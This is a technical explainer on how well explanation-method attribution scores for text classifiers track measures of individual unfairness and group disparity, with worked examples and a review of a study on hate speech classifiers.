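# Explanation scores as evidence of model fairness, and how to read a low correlation with fairness measures

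## Explanation scores, unfairness measures and the correlation between them

An explanation method takes a trained model and one of its predictions and returns an account of what produced that prediction. The most common kind for text classifiers is input attribution, which gives each token of the input (a word or a piece of a word) a numerical *attribution score* for how much it contributed to the prediction. Auditors looking for bias check the scores of *sensitive tokens*, such as "woman" or "Muslim", which mark a social group. If such a token contributes heavily to a decision, they suspect that the decision is unfair.

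Unfairness can also be measured without an explanation method. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier of online comments that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Anyone can find this gap by changing one word and running the model again. Researchers can therefore compute both the attribution scores and the change in the model's output for many predictions, and test whether the two are correlated. Sometimes they barely are, and that result is much harder to interpret than it seems.

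### One comment, followed through

In an invented example, a classifier gives the comment "My Muslim neighbour never shuts up about football" a 0.62 probability of being toxic. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the prediction is "toxic". The same classifier is then run on three altered copies of the comment.

| Version of the comment | Probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|
| "My Muslim neighbour ..." | 0.62 |
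| the same, with "Muslim" blanked out | 0.35 |
| "My Christian neighbour ..." | 0.30 |
| "My Jewish neighbour ..." | 0.48 |

Blanking out "Muslim" lowers the predicted probability that the comment is toxic by 0.27, so the word's attribution score is 0.27 under occlusion, the simplest of the methods below. Blanking out the other words in turn might give 0.19 for "shuts" and −0.06 for "football", where the negative score means that the comment looks more toxic without the word. "Muslim" is the only sensitive token, so the *reliance score* of the whole comment is also 0.27. When a comment has several sensitive tokens, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), a study of hate speech classifiers, uses the score with the largest absolute value. The study also tried sums and averages, with similar results.

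The two swapped copies yield the *individual unfairness*. Their average is 0.39, which is 0.23 away from the original 0.62. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, with $f_{\hat y}(x)$ for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, $G$ for the set of groups, $g$ for the group in the comment and $x^{(g')}$ for the copy that names group $g'$ instead:

$$IU(x)=\left|\,f_{\hat y}(x)-\frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g'\neq g} f_{\hat y}\big(x^{(g')}\big)\right|$$

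Individual unfairness averages the differences before taking the absolute value, so shifts in opposite directions cancel. If the Jewish version had scored 0.94, the copies would have averaged 0.62 and the individual unfairness would have been zero. The per-example gap that Garg and colleagues define averages the absolute differences instead, and would have been 0.32. The two formulas agree when there are only two groups.

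A *biased prediction* is one whose individual unfairness exceeds the tester's stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the prediction for the comment about the neighbour counts as biased by a wide margin.

### Where the scores come from

Occlusion is only one of four families of methods in common use, and the others can give the same word a quite different number.

Attention scores come from weights that the model computes as it runs. Most language models are transformers, which compute, for each token, how much weight to give every other token when building its representation. A word's attention score is the weight it receives. These scores require no extra computation, but *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a heated debate over whether they are valid explanations.

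Gradient methods use derivatives instead of deleting tokens. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient measures how fast the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. This gives one value for each number in the embedding, so the tester must combine the values into a single score by taking either their mean or their L2 norm (their length as a vector). Some variants first multiply the gradient by the embedding. Integrated Gradients, a widely used variant, accumulates gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

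Occlusion for text goes back to *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016), which scored a word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label after erasing it. In the film review "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", "bonehead" scored −0.82 because the sentiment classifier did better without it. If the score instead refers to the predicted class, as in the worked example, a negative value means only that the word counted against the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right.

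Shapley-value methods start from the observation that a word's effect depends on which other words are present. Suppose that "Muslim" adds 0.27 to the probability when "never shuts up" is in the comment but only 0.05 when it is not. Treating the comment as just those two pieces, the Shapley value of "Muslim" is the average, 0.16. For a full set of tokens $F$, with $f(S)$ for the output when the model has only the tokens in $S$, the general formula is

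$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have three properties. The scores and a base value sum exactly to the output; an absent feature scores zero; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, its score does not fall. Computing these values exactly requires considering every subset of the features. Eight tokens have 256 subsets and thirty have over a billion, so Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose version, estimates the values by a weighted regression on a sample of subsets.

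Occlusion, Shapley values and the mean of a gradient can be positive (towards the predicted class) or negative (away from it), while attention weights and L2 norms are magnitudes with no direction. Individual unfairness is also an absolute value, so a signed score can fail to correlate with it even when their magnitudes match. For example, suppose three predictions have reliance scores of −0.3, 0 and 0.3 and individual unfairness of 0.3, 0 and 0.3. The correlation is zero, but it becomes 1 without the minus sign. A tester who uses signed scores should therefore also report the result for their absolute values.

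### Measures for groups, and the correlation itself

Individual unfairness belongs to one prediction. Much of the literature on fairness deals instead in *group disparity*, the difference between groups in a rate such as accuracy, false positives (harmless comments marked toxic), false negatives (toxic comments let through) or positive predictions. Wang and colleagues add up how far each group's rate lies from the average over groups:

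$$\mathrm{Disp}=\sum_{g\in G}\left|\,\mathrm{rate}_g-\overline{\mathrm{rate}}\,\right|$$

If a classifier wrongly marks as toxic 4% of harmless comments about Christians, 7% of those about Jews and 13% of those about Muslims, the average rate is 8%. The disparity is the sum of the three groups' distances from that average, which is 4 + 1 + 5 = 10 percentage points. For two groups, the sum equals the difference between their rates. Because disparity is a sum over groups, a value for three religions is not directly comparable with a value for two genders.

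A model can have a disparity near zero and still weigh evidence differently for each group. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* for classifiers whose last layer is linear. Among cases with the same true label, the gap between a group's average output score and the overall average equals the sum of the gaps in the features' contributions, so positive and negative gaps can cancel. In medical image classifiers they trained to keep output gaps small, 63% to 83% of the total difference in contributions cancelled. The features in that study are internal to the network, not words, but the arithmetic is the same for any scores that sum to the output.

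The *fairness correlation* is the Pearson correlation between reliance scores and individual unfairness across one model's predictions. It uses individual unfairness, which has a value for each prediction, because a group disparity is a single number for a whole set of predictions. Pearson correlation measures how closely the relationship between two quantities follows a straight line. It runs from −1 (one quantity falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1.

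Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, replaces each value with its rank and then does the same calculation, so it measures only how closely the two orderings agree. The choice of correlation matters when a few values are extreme. With reliance scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and individual unfairness of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the orderings match and the rank correlation is 1, but the Pearson correlation is 0.80 because the last point lies far from the line through the other three.

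### What people want the scores for

Official documents often express the hope that explanations will help with fairness. *Beyond XAI* (2023) cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also discuss fairness. Balkır and colleagues spell out the usually implicit argument that biased predictions come from faulty reasoning the model learned from biased data, so anyone who can see that reasoning can find the fault. Attribution scores are also practical because they need only the original text. Fairness measures that swap one group for another need a sensible counterpart sentence, and changing one word of "Christians go to church" does not produce a natural sentence about Jews.

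For a long time, there was little evidence that explanation methods could help detect unfairness in models. Balkır and colleagues searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found only a handful that used these methods to uncover social bias. All but one of those papers just demonstrated the approach on a few examples.

"Helping with fairness" can mean at least three different tasks, and success at one does not imply success at the others. The least demanding is flagging individual predictions. For example, a moderation team that runs one classifier may want to send the comments with the highest reliance scores to a human reviewer. The scores then only need to rank this model's biased predictions near the top, and the fairness correlation is a reasonable, though indirect, test of whether they do.

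Choosing between models is harder because the reliance scores must be comparable from one network to another, and nothing in their definition guarantees this. A developer with five candidate classifiers might average the reliance scores of each and deploy the one with the lowest average. The test that matches this use is a rank correlation, across models, between average reliance and measured unfairness. A high fairness correlation within each model does not imply a high correlation across models.

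Certifying that a model is fair is a different kind of claim, because it treats low reliance on a sensitive feature as proof that there is no unfairness. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) sorted the claims of 175 articles into seven types, one of which is that explanations let people report on formal fairness. It found work that reads low importance of a sensitive feature as a guarantee of equal rates of positive predictions, and it objects that low importance is neither sufficient nor necessary for group fairness. A classifier can ignore the word "Muslim" but react to "mosque", which carries much the same information. And where groups really differ in how often the positive label applies, the model may need to use the group term to produce equal rates. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard,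 2026) goes further, arguing that the structure of methods applied from outside to a finished model prevents them from certifying that its reasoning is fair. It argues that fair reasoning depends on what would happen if the group were different, which observed data cannot settle without causal assumptions. For group disparity, the argument of Deck and colleagues is enough to rule out certification, even if explanation scores correlate highly with fairness measures.

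### Four readings of a low correlation

If a tester finds a correlation of 0.1 between explanation scores and an unfairness measure for a toxicity classifier, the team may wonder whether to stop using the explanation method or worry less about the classifier's fairness.

The explanation may be weak. Attribution scores estimate what drives the output, and methods vary in *faithfulness*, which is how well their scores reflect what actually drives it. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that methods tend to give different scores for the same input to the same model, and that some systematically favour particular words or positions. The plain gradient, for example, heavily favoured the start of the text. In the comment about the neighbour, "Muslim" is the second word, so a method that favours early words could score it highly because of its position alone.

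A low correlation may also mean that the model has little bias. If no swap changes any prediction by more than a percentage point, there is almost no variation for the reliance scores to track, and even a good method will produce a low correlation (an effect called *range restriction*). The small changes would be a good sign for the classifier, but the correlation would not show whether the method works.

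A low correlation could also arise because the two measures make different comparisons. Occlusion measures how a classifier's output changes when a group term is blanked out, whereas individual unfairness measures how it changes when the term is replaced with another group's. A classifier that raises its score by the same amount whenever any religion is mentioned would show high reliance on religious terms and no individual unfairness, and both numbers would be correct. Balkır and colleagues make the broader point that nearly all fairness metrics concern outcomes, while explanations are meant to show the process that leads to them.

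Finally, the data may be too noisy to tell whether the explanation method is useful. A correlation of 0.2 from 30 predictions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.17 to 0.52, which is consistent with both a useless method and a fairly good one. The measurements can also add noise. For example, Kernel SHAP can give the same word a different score when it samples different subsets. A measure's *reliability* is the share of its variance that reflects real differences, and low reliability in either measure pulls the expected correlation towards zero.

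Several of these can be true at once. A weak method needs replacing and a small sample needs enlarging, but neither change is needed if the classifier has no bias to find. The correlation of 0.1 alone does not show which of these apply.

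## Choosing the measure of unfairness to check explanations against

A reliance score describes how a single prediction depends on the group terms in a text. Measures of unfairness compare either two versions of a text or groups of people. Some of these measures would correlate poorly with reliance scores even if the explanation method were perfect, so a tester should check the choice of measure before blaming the method. Individual unfairness is a reasonable match for reliance scores, but group disparity is a poor one except under conditions that real data rarely meet.

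### Swapping a group term and blanking it out

Individual unfairness has a simple relationship with occlusion scores. In the comment about the neighbour, "Muslim" had an occlusion score of 0.27. In the swapped copies, "Christian" scores −0.05 (0.30 minus 0.35) and "Jewish" scores 0.13 (0.48 minus 0.35). The scores for "Christian" and "Jewish" average 0.04, which is 0.23 away from 0.27, and 0.23 is the individual unfairness of the comment. The two calculations always agree, because the probability for the blanked-out sentence is part of every score and cancels. With $r_g$ for the occlusion score of group $g$'s term in a given sentence, and all scores referring to the class predicted for the original,

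$$IU(x)=\left|\,r_g-\frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g'\neq g} r_{g'}\right|$$

An auditor who explains only the original comment sees $r_g$ and none of the other scores. That is enough if the other groups' terms barely move the prediction, or move it by about the same amount in every sentence. It is not enough if all the terms move the prediction up and down together, as in a classifier that reacts equally to any mention of religion. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports a possible example in Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. Replacing one religion with another changed the toxicity score less, on average, than swaps on other topics did, and the paper conjectures that the classifier rates all references to religion as similarly toxic.

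### When a zero score means parity

Group disparity is further from what a reliance score measures. The simplest group criterion is demographic parity, also called statistical parity, which requires the model's predictions to be independent of the group. In *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020) claimed that a model satisfies demographic parity if the Shapley value of the protected attribute (race, for example) is negligible, and that a mean absolute Shapley value well above zero indicates a violation.

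They tried this on COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They had no access to the tool, so they trained a substitute model to predict its scores from a public dataset, with race as one of the inputs. Race had a mean absolute Shapley value of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for a randomly shuffled race column. This shows that race helps predict COMPAS scores when the other recorded features are known, but COMPAS may not use race, because race in the substitute may stand in for inputs that the dataset lacks.

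Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, worked out a case in which the claim is true. Take a linear model $f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j x_j$ whose features are all independent of one another, and let the protected attribute be feature $i$. Its Shapley value is

$$\phi_i(x)=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$$

If the attribute varies in the data, this is zero for everyone only when $\beta_i=0$. The prediction then depends only on features that carry no information about the group, so parity holds. If $\beta_i$ is not zero, the prediction shifts with the group and no other feature can offset the shift, so parity fails.

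The same formula shows a problem with the tests that Jain and colleagues propose for other group criteria. Equal opportunity compares groups only among people who merit the favourable outcome, and equalised odds compares them separately for each true outcome. For both, Jain and colleagues compare the distribution of race's Shapley values in one group with that in the other. But in the linear case race has a single Shapley value per group, and the distance between the two values equals the size of the coefficient on race, whatever the true outcome. All three tests therefore check only whether the model uses race. Their COMPAS results are close to this pattern, with a distance of 0.110 for one outcome and 0.100 for the other. Yet the criteria themselves differ. Popoola and Sheppard cite the well-known result that demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration (predicted probabilities that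 match actual frequencies) cannot all hold when the positive label is more common in one group. A reliance score also does not use true labels, so it cannot distinguish a group term that pushes a comment towards the right answer from one that pushes it towards an error.

### An unused attribute that still predicts the outcome

Real features are seldom independent, and without independence the claim fails even for a very simple model. In the counterexample of Mougan and colleagues, a feature $X_1$ takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the protected attribute is its square, $X_2=X_1^2$, which gives two groups, 1 and 4. The model is linear and uses only $X_1$. With an intercept of 0 and a coefficient of 1, its prediction is $X_1$.

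| $X_1$ | Group ($X_2$) | Prediction | Shapley value of $X_2$ | Selected if the prediction exceeds 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | −2 | 0 | no |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | yes |

The model selects half of group 4 and nobody from group 1, although the protected attribute has a Shapley value of zero for everyone. The average prediction is zero in both groups, so a tester who compared only average scores would also miss the disparity.

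The result does not depend on which kind of Shapley value the tester uses. The *interventional* kind fills in missing features with values from the whole dataset, regardless of the features that are present. $X_2$ does not appear in the model's formula, so changing it has no effect and its Shapley value is zero. The *observational* kind fills in missing features from cases that match the features that are present, so $X_2$ can get a nonzero value if it carries information about $X_1$. Here, its Shapley value is half the average of $X_1$ within the group. The values of $X_1$ are −2 and 2 in group 4 and −1 and 1 in group 1, so both averages are zero.

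The symmetry matters only for the observational kind, which would usually give the group some credit for a more ordinary proxy. Blanking out a word is closer to the interventional kind because it leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so "Muslim" gets no credit for anything "mosque" contributes.

In *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022) make the same mistake with gradients. Their score is a weighted average of how sharply the output responds to each input feature, and they prove that its value for the protected features is zero whenever a model satisfies statistical parity. In the proof, they take parity to mean that the output stays the same when only the protected features change. That rules out a direct effect of the protected features, but predictions can still differ between the groups.

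An example in their appendix shows how large the difference can be. A hiring rule adds years of education to hair length and hires anyone whose total exceeds 11. Education is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and hair length averages 2 for men and 10 for women, with a variance of 10. Gender is not an input, so the gradient for gender is zero, but the rule would hire about 82% of the women and 18% of the men. Krishna and colleagues recommend multiplying the gradient for hair length by the rate at which hair length changes with gender. This gives a non-zero score, but the tester must already know which feature is the proxy and have group labels to estimate the rate.

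### Equal predictions from unequal contributions

The Shapley values of all the features together contain more information about parity than the Shapley value of the protected attribute alone. A prediction is a constant plus the sum of its Shapley values. If these values have the same joint distribution in every group, then so does their sum, and the predictions are independent of the group. Mougan and colleagues call this condition *equal treatment* and prove that it implies demographic parity. So if parity fails, the joint distribution of Shapley values must differ between groups. In the example with $X_1^2$, the Shapley values of $X_1$ are −1 and 1 in group 1 but −2 and 2 in group 4.

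Parity, however, does not imply that explanations are the same for both groups. In a simplified version of their counterexample, a model adds two features. Everyone in group A has −2 for the first and 2 for the second, and everyone in group B has the reverse. All predictions are zero, so parity is perfect. If the groups are equally large, each feature averages zero and its Shapley value equals the feature itself, so the first feature lowers the prediction for everyone in group A and raises it for everyone in group B. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a thesis that includes the work with Mougan, Ferrara (2026) uses this kind of cancellation to argue that testing outcomes is not enough.

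To test for equal treatment, Mougan and colleagues train a second classifier to predict a person's group from the Shapley values of all features except the protected attribute. If this second classifier does better than chance on new data, the original model treats the groups differently. For text, a tester would also have to leave out the scores of the sensitive tokens, because they would reveal the group. Even then, the standard is demanding, because if comments about one group are toxic more often, an accurate classifier violates demographic parity and therefore equal treatment.

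Cancellation also occurs in trained networks. Özbulak and colleagues, whose medical image classifiers hid most of their contribution differences in this way, measure it with a *cancellation ratio*. With $\Delta_k$ for the difference between a group's average contribution from feature $k$ and the overall average, among cases with the same true label, the ratio is

$$C=1-\frac{\left|\sum_k\Delta_k\right|}{\sum_k|\Delta_k|}$$

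If three features have differences of 0.10, −0.07 and 0.01, the output gap is 0.04, the total difference is 0.18 and the ratio is 0.78.

They then added a penalty on contribution differences to three existing training methods that penalise output gaps. Adding it to one of these methods on images of skin lesions reduced the total contribution difference from 0.427 to 0.178 and the cancellation ratio from 0.735 to 0.347. These averages imply that the gap in output scores stayed at roughly 0.11 to 0.12, so contribution differences can fall by more than half while the output gap barely changes.

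Özbulak and colleagues also report that the penalty reduced the gap in error rates by 9% to 39% across six comparisons. Part of that reduction may come from model selection, because they chose the best setting on the test data, from 25 settings with the extra penalty but only five without it.

### Attributing the disparity itself

A different approach is to change what the Shapley values explain. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, divide the disparity among the features instead of dividing up individual predictions. For two groups, $a=0$ and $a=1$, which make up shares $p(0)$ and $p(1)$ of the data, they replace the model's output $f(x)$ with

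$$g_a(x)=f(x)\,\frac{(-1)^a}{p(a)}$$

The value of a set of features $S$ is then

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\,g_a(x_S\sqcup x'_{N\setminus S})\,\big]$$

Here the features in $S$ keep their real values, the rest come from a randomly drawn case $x'$, and $a$ remains the person's true group. The usual Shapley formula turns $v$ into a score for each feature, and averaging a feature's scores over the dataset gives its share of the disparity.

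The factor in $g_a$ is positive for group 0 and negative for group 1, and dividing by each group's share turns the average over everyone into a difference between group averages. The scores therefore sum to the average prediction in group 0 minus the average prediction in group 1. For an additive model, each feature's score is the difference between its average contributions in the two groups.

Begley and colleagues tested this on census data, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They retrained the model to suppress the influence of sex, and the score for sex fell to zero. But the retrained model made the same prediction as the original in over 98% of test cases, and the difference between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The retrained model used marital status and family relationship as proxies for sex, and their scores rose. An auditor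 who looked only at the score for sex would have concluded that retraining had solved the problem.

Another of their models shows the opposite error. They corrected the original model to roughly satisfy demographic parity. In the corrected version, sex and relationship almost exactly offset the effects of marital status and the other features, so reliance on sex helped to reduce the disparity.

This method explains differences between average predictions, so in the example with $X_1^2$ it would give both features a score of zero. A tester would have to apply it to the decisions at the threshold of 1.5, and it would then assign the whole gap of 50 percentage points to $X_1$. The scores describe a dataset, not a single prediction, so they cannot replace reliance scores in a fairness correlation. They also sum to the disparity by construction, so checking their total against the disparity tests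 nothing. They are still useful for finding which features produce a disparity that the tester has already measured.

### When the swap is a bad comparison

Individual unfairness is therefore the natural choice for checking reliance scores, but its accuracy depends on the quality of the swapped sentences. Some swaps produce nonsense, such as turning "The lady is pregnant" into "The man is pregnant". A classifier may react to the strangeness of such a sentence, and the measure would count that reaction as bias. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) rules out these swaps by accepting a swapped sentence only if it is grammatical and factually possible.

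Grammar is a bigger problem in languages with more inflection than English. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) found swaps that put "jong" (young) before a plural noun, where Dutch requires "jonge", and others that put the adjective "Turkish" where the sentence needed a noun. The study used a language model to estimate how likely each sentence was, but ungrammatical sentences did not reliably score lower, as they should have.

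Other swaps are grammatical but change how offensive the sentence is. Garg and colleagues give the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult, so a good toxicity classifier should score them differently, and requiring equal scores could harm the more vulnerable group. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) uses sentence likelihood to find and discard such pairs. Training on the remaining pairs improved fairness under swaps and hardly affected hate speech detection. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) likewise argues that a model should treat groups equally only where the context makes the sentences comparable. Testers who filter pairs should report how many they dropped, because removing the pairs with the largest score changes also makes a model look fairer.

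A swap can also change too little if it leaves other details that depend on the group as they were. In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) require those details to change too, so that a "husband" whose recorded sex changes becomes a "wife". In their example of a small hiring program, ethnicity can add five places to the rank of an applicant's college (a lower rank is better). The program hires applicants whose college ranks in the top five, or whose years of experience minus college rank is greater than −5. It doesn't use ethnicity directly, so changing ethnicity alone would not change the decision. An applicant with 13 years of experience and a college ranked 16th scores −3 and is hired. If the applicant's ethnicity changed and the college's rank changed with it to 21st, the score would be −8 and the applicant would be rejected.

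When the researchers changed the ethnicity of 30,000 simulated applicants and adjusted college rank to match, the decision changed for 2,250 of them. Changing ethnicity alone would have changed no decisions. A reliance score for ethnicity would also be zero, so it would agree perfectly with the ethnicity-only test and miss all 2,250 cases. Tests on text involve the same choice between changing one feature and changing related ones too. If a comment about a "Muslim neighbour" also mentions a mosque, changing both words tests more of the model's behaviour, but a reliance score for "Muslim" would not cover the effect of changing "mosque".

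Both reliance scores and swaps depend on a list of sensitive words. Wang and colleagues tested how much the list's completeness matters by computing reliance on just five pronouns, such as "he" and "her", while measuring unfairness with their full list of 222 words per gender. The results hardly changed. Pronouns are probably a favourable case, because they are among the most common gendered words, and race and religion have no equivalent. The study also excluded comments that name more than one group, which avoids ambiguous swaps but leaves out comments that compare groups.

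No list of group terms contains every proxy. Krishna and colleagues looked for proxies by training a second classifier to predict gender from the text and giving more weight to the words it relied on, which included "social", "architecture" and "cheated". They then asked crowd workers whether gender bias had influenced 900 wrong predictions in each of two datasets. For predictions of occupation from biographies, gradient scores weighted by a list of gendered words correlated at 0.34 with the workers' judgements, and weighting by the gender classifier raised this to 0.40. For toxic comments, the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.36.

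The approach depends on the quality of the gender classifier. When the researchers removed half of the classifier's female training examples, the correlation for biographies dropped to 0.26, below the 0.33 for a simple swap measure. The workers also agreed only moderately with each other, which limits how high any of these correlations could be.

Bias against a dialect is even harder to check for. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found systematic prejudice against African American English in hate speech detection. A comment in that dialect may not mention any group, and then it has no sensitive token to score and no group term to swap.

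Random variation between runs of a model can also look like unfairness. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one detail, such as gender, in the profiles of survey respondents that language models were simulating. Repeated runs with no change still produced an average standardised effect of about 0.09 with 100 profiles. Individual unfairness is especially prone to this because it is an absolute value, so random differences cannot cancel out. If each probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, an unbiased model with two groups would still have an average individual unfairness of about 0.023. A tester should therefore rerun unchanged texts and compare the result with the effect of the swaps.

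### Matching measures to reliance scores

The choice between individual and group measures can reverse a conclusion about the same model. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, counterfactual data augmentation reduced individual unfairness but often increased group disparity. Differences in reliance between groups also predicted group disparity across models no better than chance. The table shows what a reliance score could contribute for each measure if the explanation method worked perfectly.

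| Measure of unfairness | What a reliance score can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Individual unfairness, changing only the group term | Which predictions are likely to change, if other groups' terms have small or steady effects | Whether another group's term would have had the same effect |
| Individual unfairness, also changing details that depend on the group | The part of the effect that comes from the group term | The part that comes from proxies, such as "mosque" or college rank |
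| Demographic parity | Whether the model uses the group term directly, which settles the matter for linear models with independent features | Disparity from proxies, or whether using the group term reduces the disparity |
| Differences in error rates, including equalised odds | Whether the group term influences predictions | Whether that influence causes errors or prevents them |
| Equal treatment, as Mougan and colleagues define it | A difference in how the model uses the group term | Differences in other features, including those that cancel in the output |
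| Differences between dialects | Nothing, if the text contains no sensitive token | Whether the dialect itself changes the prediction |

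## Measuring the agreement: a study of hate speech classifiers

Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) ran the first large quantitative comparison of reliance scores with individual unfairness, using hate speech classifiers. On one model, their best explanation methods reached a fairness correlation above 0.6, while their worst stayed below 0.1 on the same predictions. Others can reuse most of their procedure for similar tests, but some of its details affect the result. One of the best methods is also so similar to the unfairness measure that some agreement is guaranteed.

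### The procedure

The study used Civil Comments and Jigsaw, two public datasets of online comments labeled for toxicity. It covered race (black and white), gender (female and male) and religion (Christian, Muslim and Jewish). It left out comments that insult a group with a slur, because a slur can be a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic. Every group contributed the same number of test comments, and the race test on Civil Comments had 4,000 in total.

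Two of the models, BERT and RoBERTa, are fairly small networks that the researchers trained to classify comments. The others, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen3-4B, are general-purpose language models with a few billion parameters. The researchers gave them a description of toxicity and a comment, and asked for a yes-or-no answer. They also tested versions of each model after attempts to reduce its bias.

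For each prediction, they computed individual unfairness from the swapped copies and a reliance score from each of 16 variants of explanation methods. Fourteen variants ran on both kinds of model, one only on the small networks and one only on the language models. They then sorted the predictions into cells by predicted class and by group. Race gives four cells, one of which holds the comments about black people that the model called toxic. Within each cell they computed the Pearson correlation between reliance and unfairness. With $r_{c,g}$ for the correlation among predictions of class $c$ about group $g$, the figure they report for each method is

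$$\mathrm{FC}=\frac{1}{2|G|}\sum_{c}\sum_{g\in G}\left|r_{c,g}\right|$$

Computing the correlation within each group makes the test harder to pass. Suppose comments about black people all have reliance scores near 0.3 and individual unfairness near 0.10, while comments about white people have scores near 0.1 and unfairness near 0.02. The correlation across all the comments would be high even if the two measures were unrelated within each group. In that case, a moderator could do as well without the reliance scores, or any explanation method, by flagging every comment about black people.

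The absolute values matter because the sign of a score depends on the predicted class. If the word "black" pushes a classifier towards "toxic", it gets a positive score in comments that the classifier labels toxic, and higher scores go with more unfairness. In comments that the classifier labels harmless, the word gets a negative score because it counts against the prediction, and lower scores go with more unfairness. If one cell had a correlation of 0.5 and another −0.5, a plain average would be zero even though the scores track unfairness in both.

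Averaging absolute values has two drawbacks. Attention weights and L2 norms have no direction, so a negative correlation means that higher reliance goes with less unfairness. The method has failed in that case, but the absolute value raises the average as if it had succeeded. The average is also above zero by chance alone. With 1,000 predictions in each cell and no real relationship, it would be about 0.025, and a cell with only 20 predictions would have an absolute correlation of about 0.18 on average. To find the chance level for real data, a tester can shuffle the unfairness values within each cell many times and recompute the average each time.

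### Results for race

The table gives the fairness correlations for race on Civil Comments, for BERT and Qwen3-4B without any debiasing.

| Explanation method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Attention rollout | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
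| DeepLift, L2 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Input × gradient, L2 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Attention flow | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | not run |
| Input × gradient, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DeepLift, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Progressive Inference | not run | 0.03 |

Attention rollout and attention flow combine attention weights across the network's layers. DeepLift compares the network's activations with those for a neutral reference input. DecompX follows each token's contribution through the layers, and Progressive Inference uses the predictions a language model would make partway through the text.

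No method was best on both models. Attention did as well as occlusion on BERT but fell to 0.14 on Qwen3-4B, so a method chosen from results on one model could do poorly on another. Wang and colleagues report that, in most settings, the correlations of the best methods were statistically significant in all cells or all but one. Significance does not show that a method is useful, however, because in a cell of 1,000 predictions a correlation of just over 0.06 is significant at the 5% level.

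Another result suggests that explanation scores can be useful even when their correlation with fairness measures is only 0.32. As a baseline for judging Qwen3-4B's own reports of bias, the study split the model's 4,000 race predictions into two halves by gradient L2 reliance. Average individual unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in the high-reliance half and 0.09 in the other. The high-reliance half therefore contained 98% of the measured unfairness, so a moderation team that reviewed only that half would miss very little of it.

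Some of this success may have nothing to do with group terms. Changing any word moves an uncertain prediction more than a confident one. If a swap lowers the log-odds of the predicted class by 0.5, a probability of 0.50 falls by 12 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 falls by only 0.6 points. If the attribution scores explain probabilities, their gradients also shrink as the model becomes more confident. Reliance and unfairness could then rise together just because the model is unsure. A tester can check this by replacing the reliance score with the score of an ordinary word in the same comment, or with a simple measure of the model's uncertainty. If either predicts unfairness about as well, the reliance score adds little.

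Kernel SHAP may also have done poorly because of how the researchers ran it, not because of a problem with Shapley values. Occlusion runs the model once for each token. Kernel SHAP took less than half as long as occlusion on BERT and about a third as long on Qwen3-4B, which suggests that it used fewer runs than there were tokens. If so, its regression had fewer data points than unknown scores, which would have made the estimates noisy.

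### Magnitudes and signed averages

How the gradient was reduced to a single number made more difference than the choice between most of the methods. On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient had a fairness correlation of 0.50 and its mean had 0.06, although both use the same derivatives.

The mean does badly because positive and negative values cancel. Suppose that an embedding has four numbers and that the output's derivatives with respect to them are 0.9, −0.8, 0.1 and −0.2. The mean is zero, which suggests that the word has no effect. The L2 norm is 1.22, which correctly indicates that the output is sensitive to the word. Testers should also check what a paper or software package means by "mean". *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022), which studies a different language task, uses the term for the average of absolute values, which would be 0.5 in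 this example.

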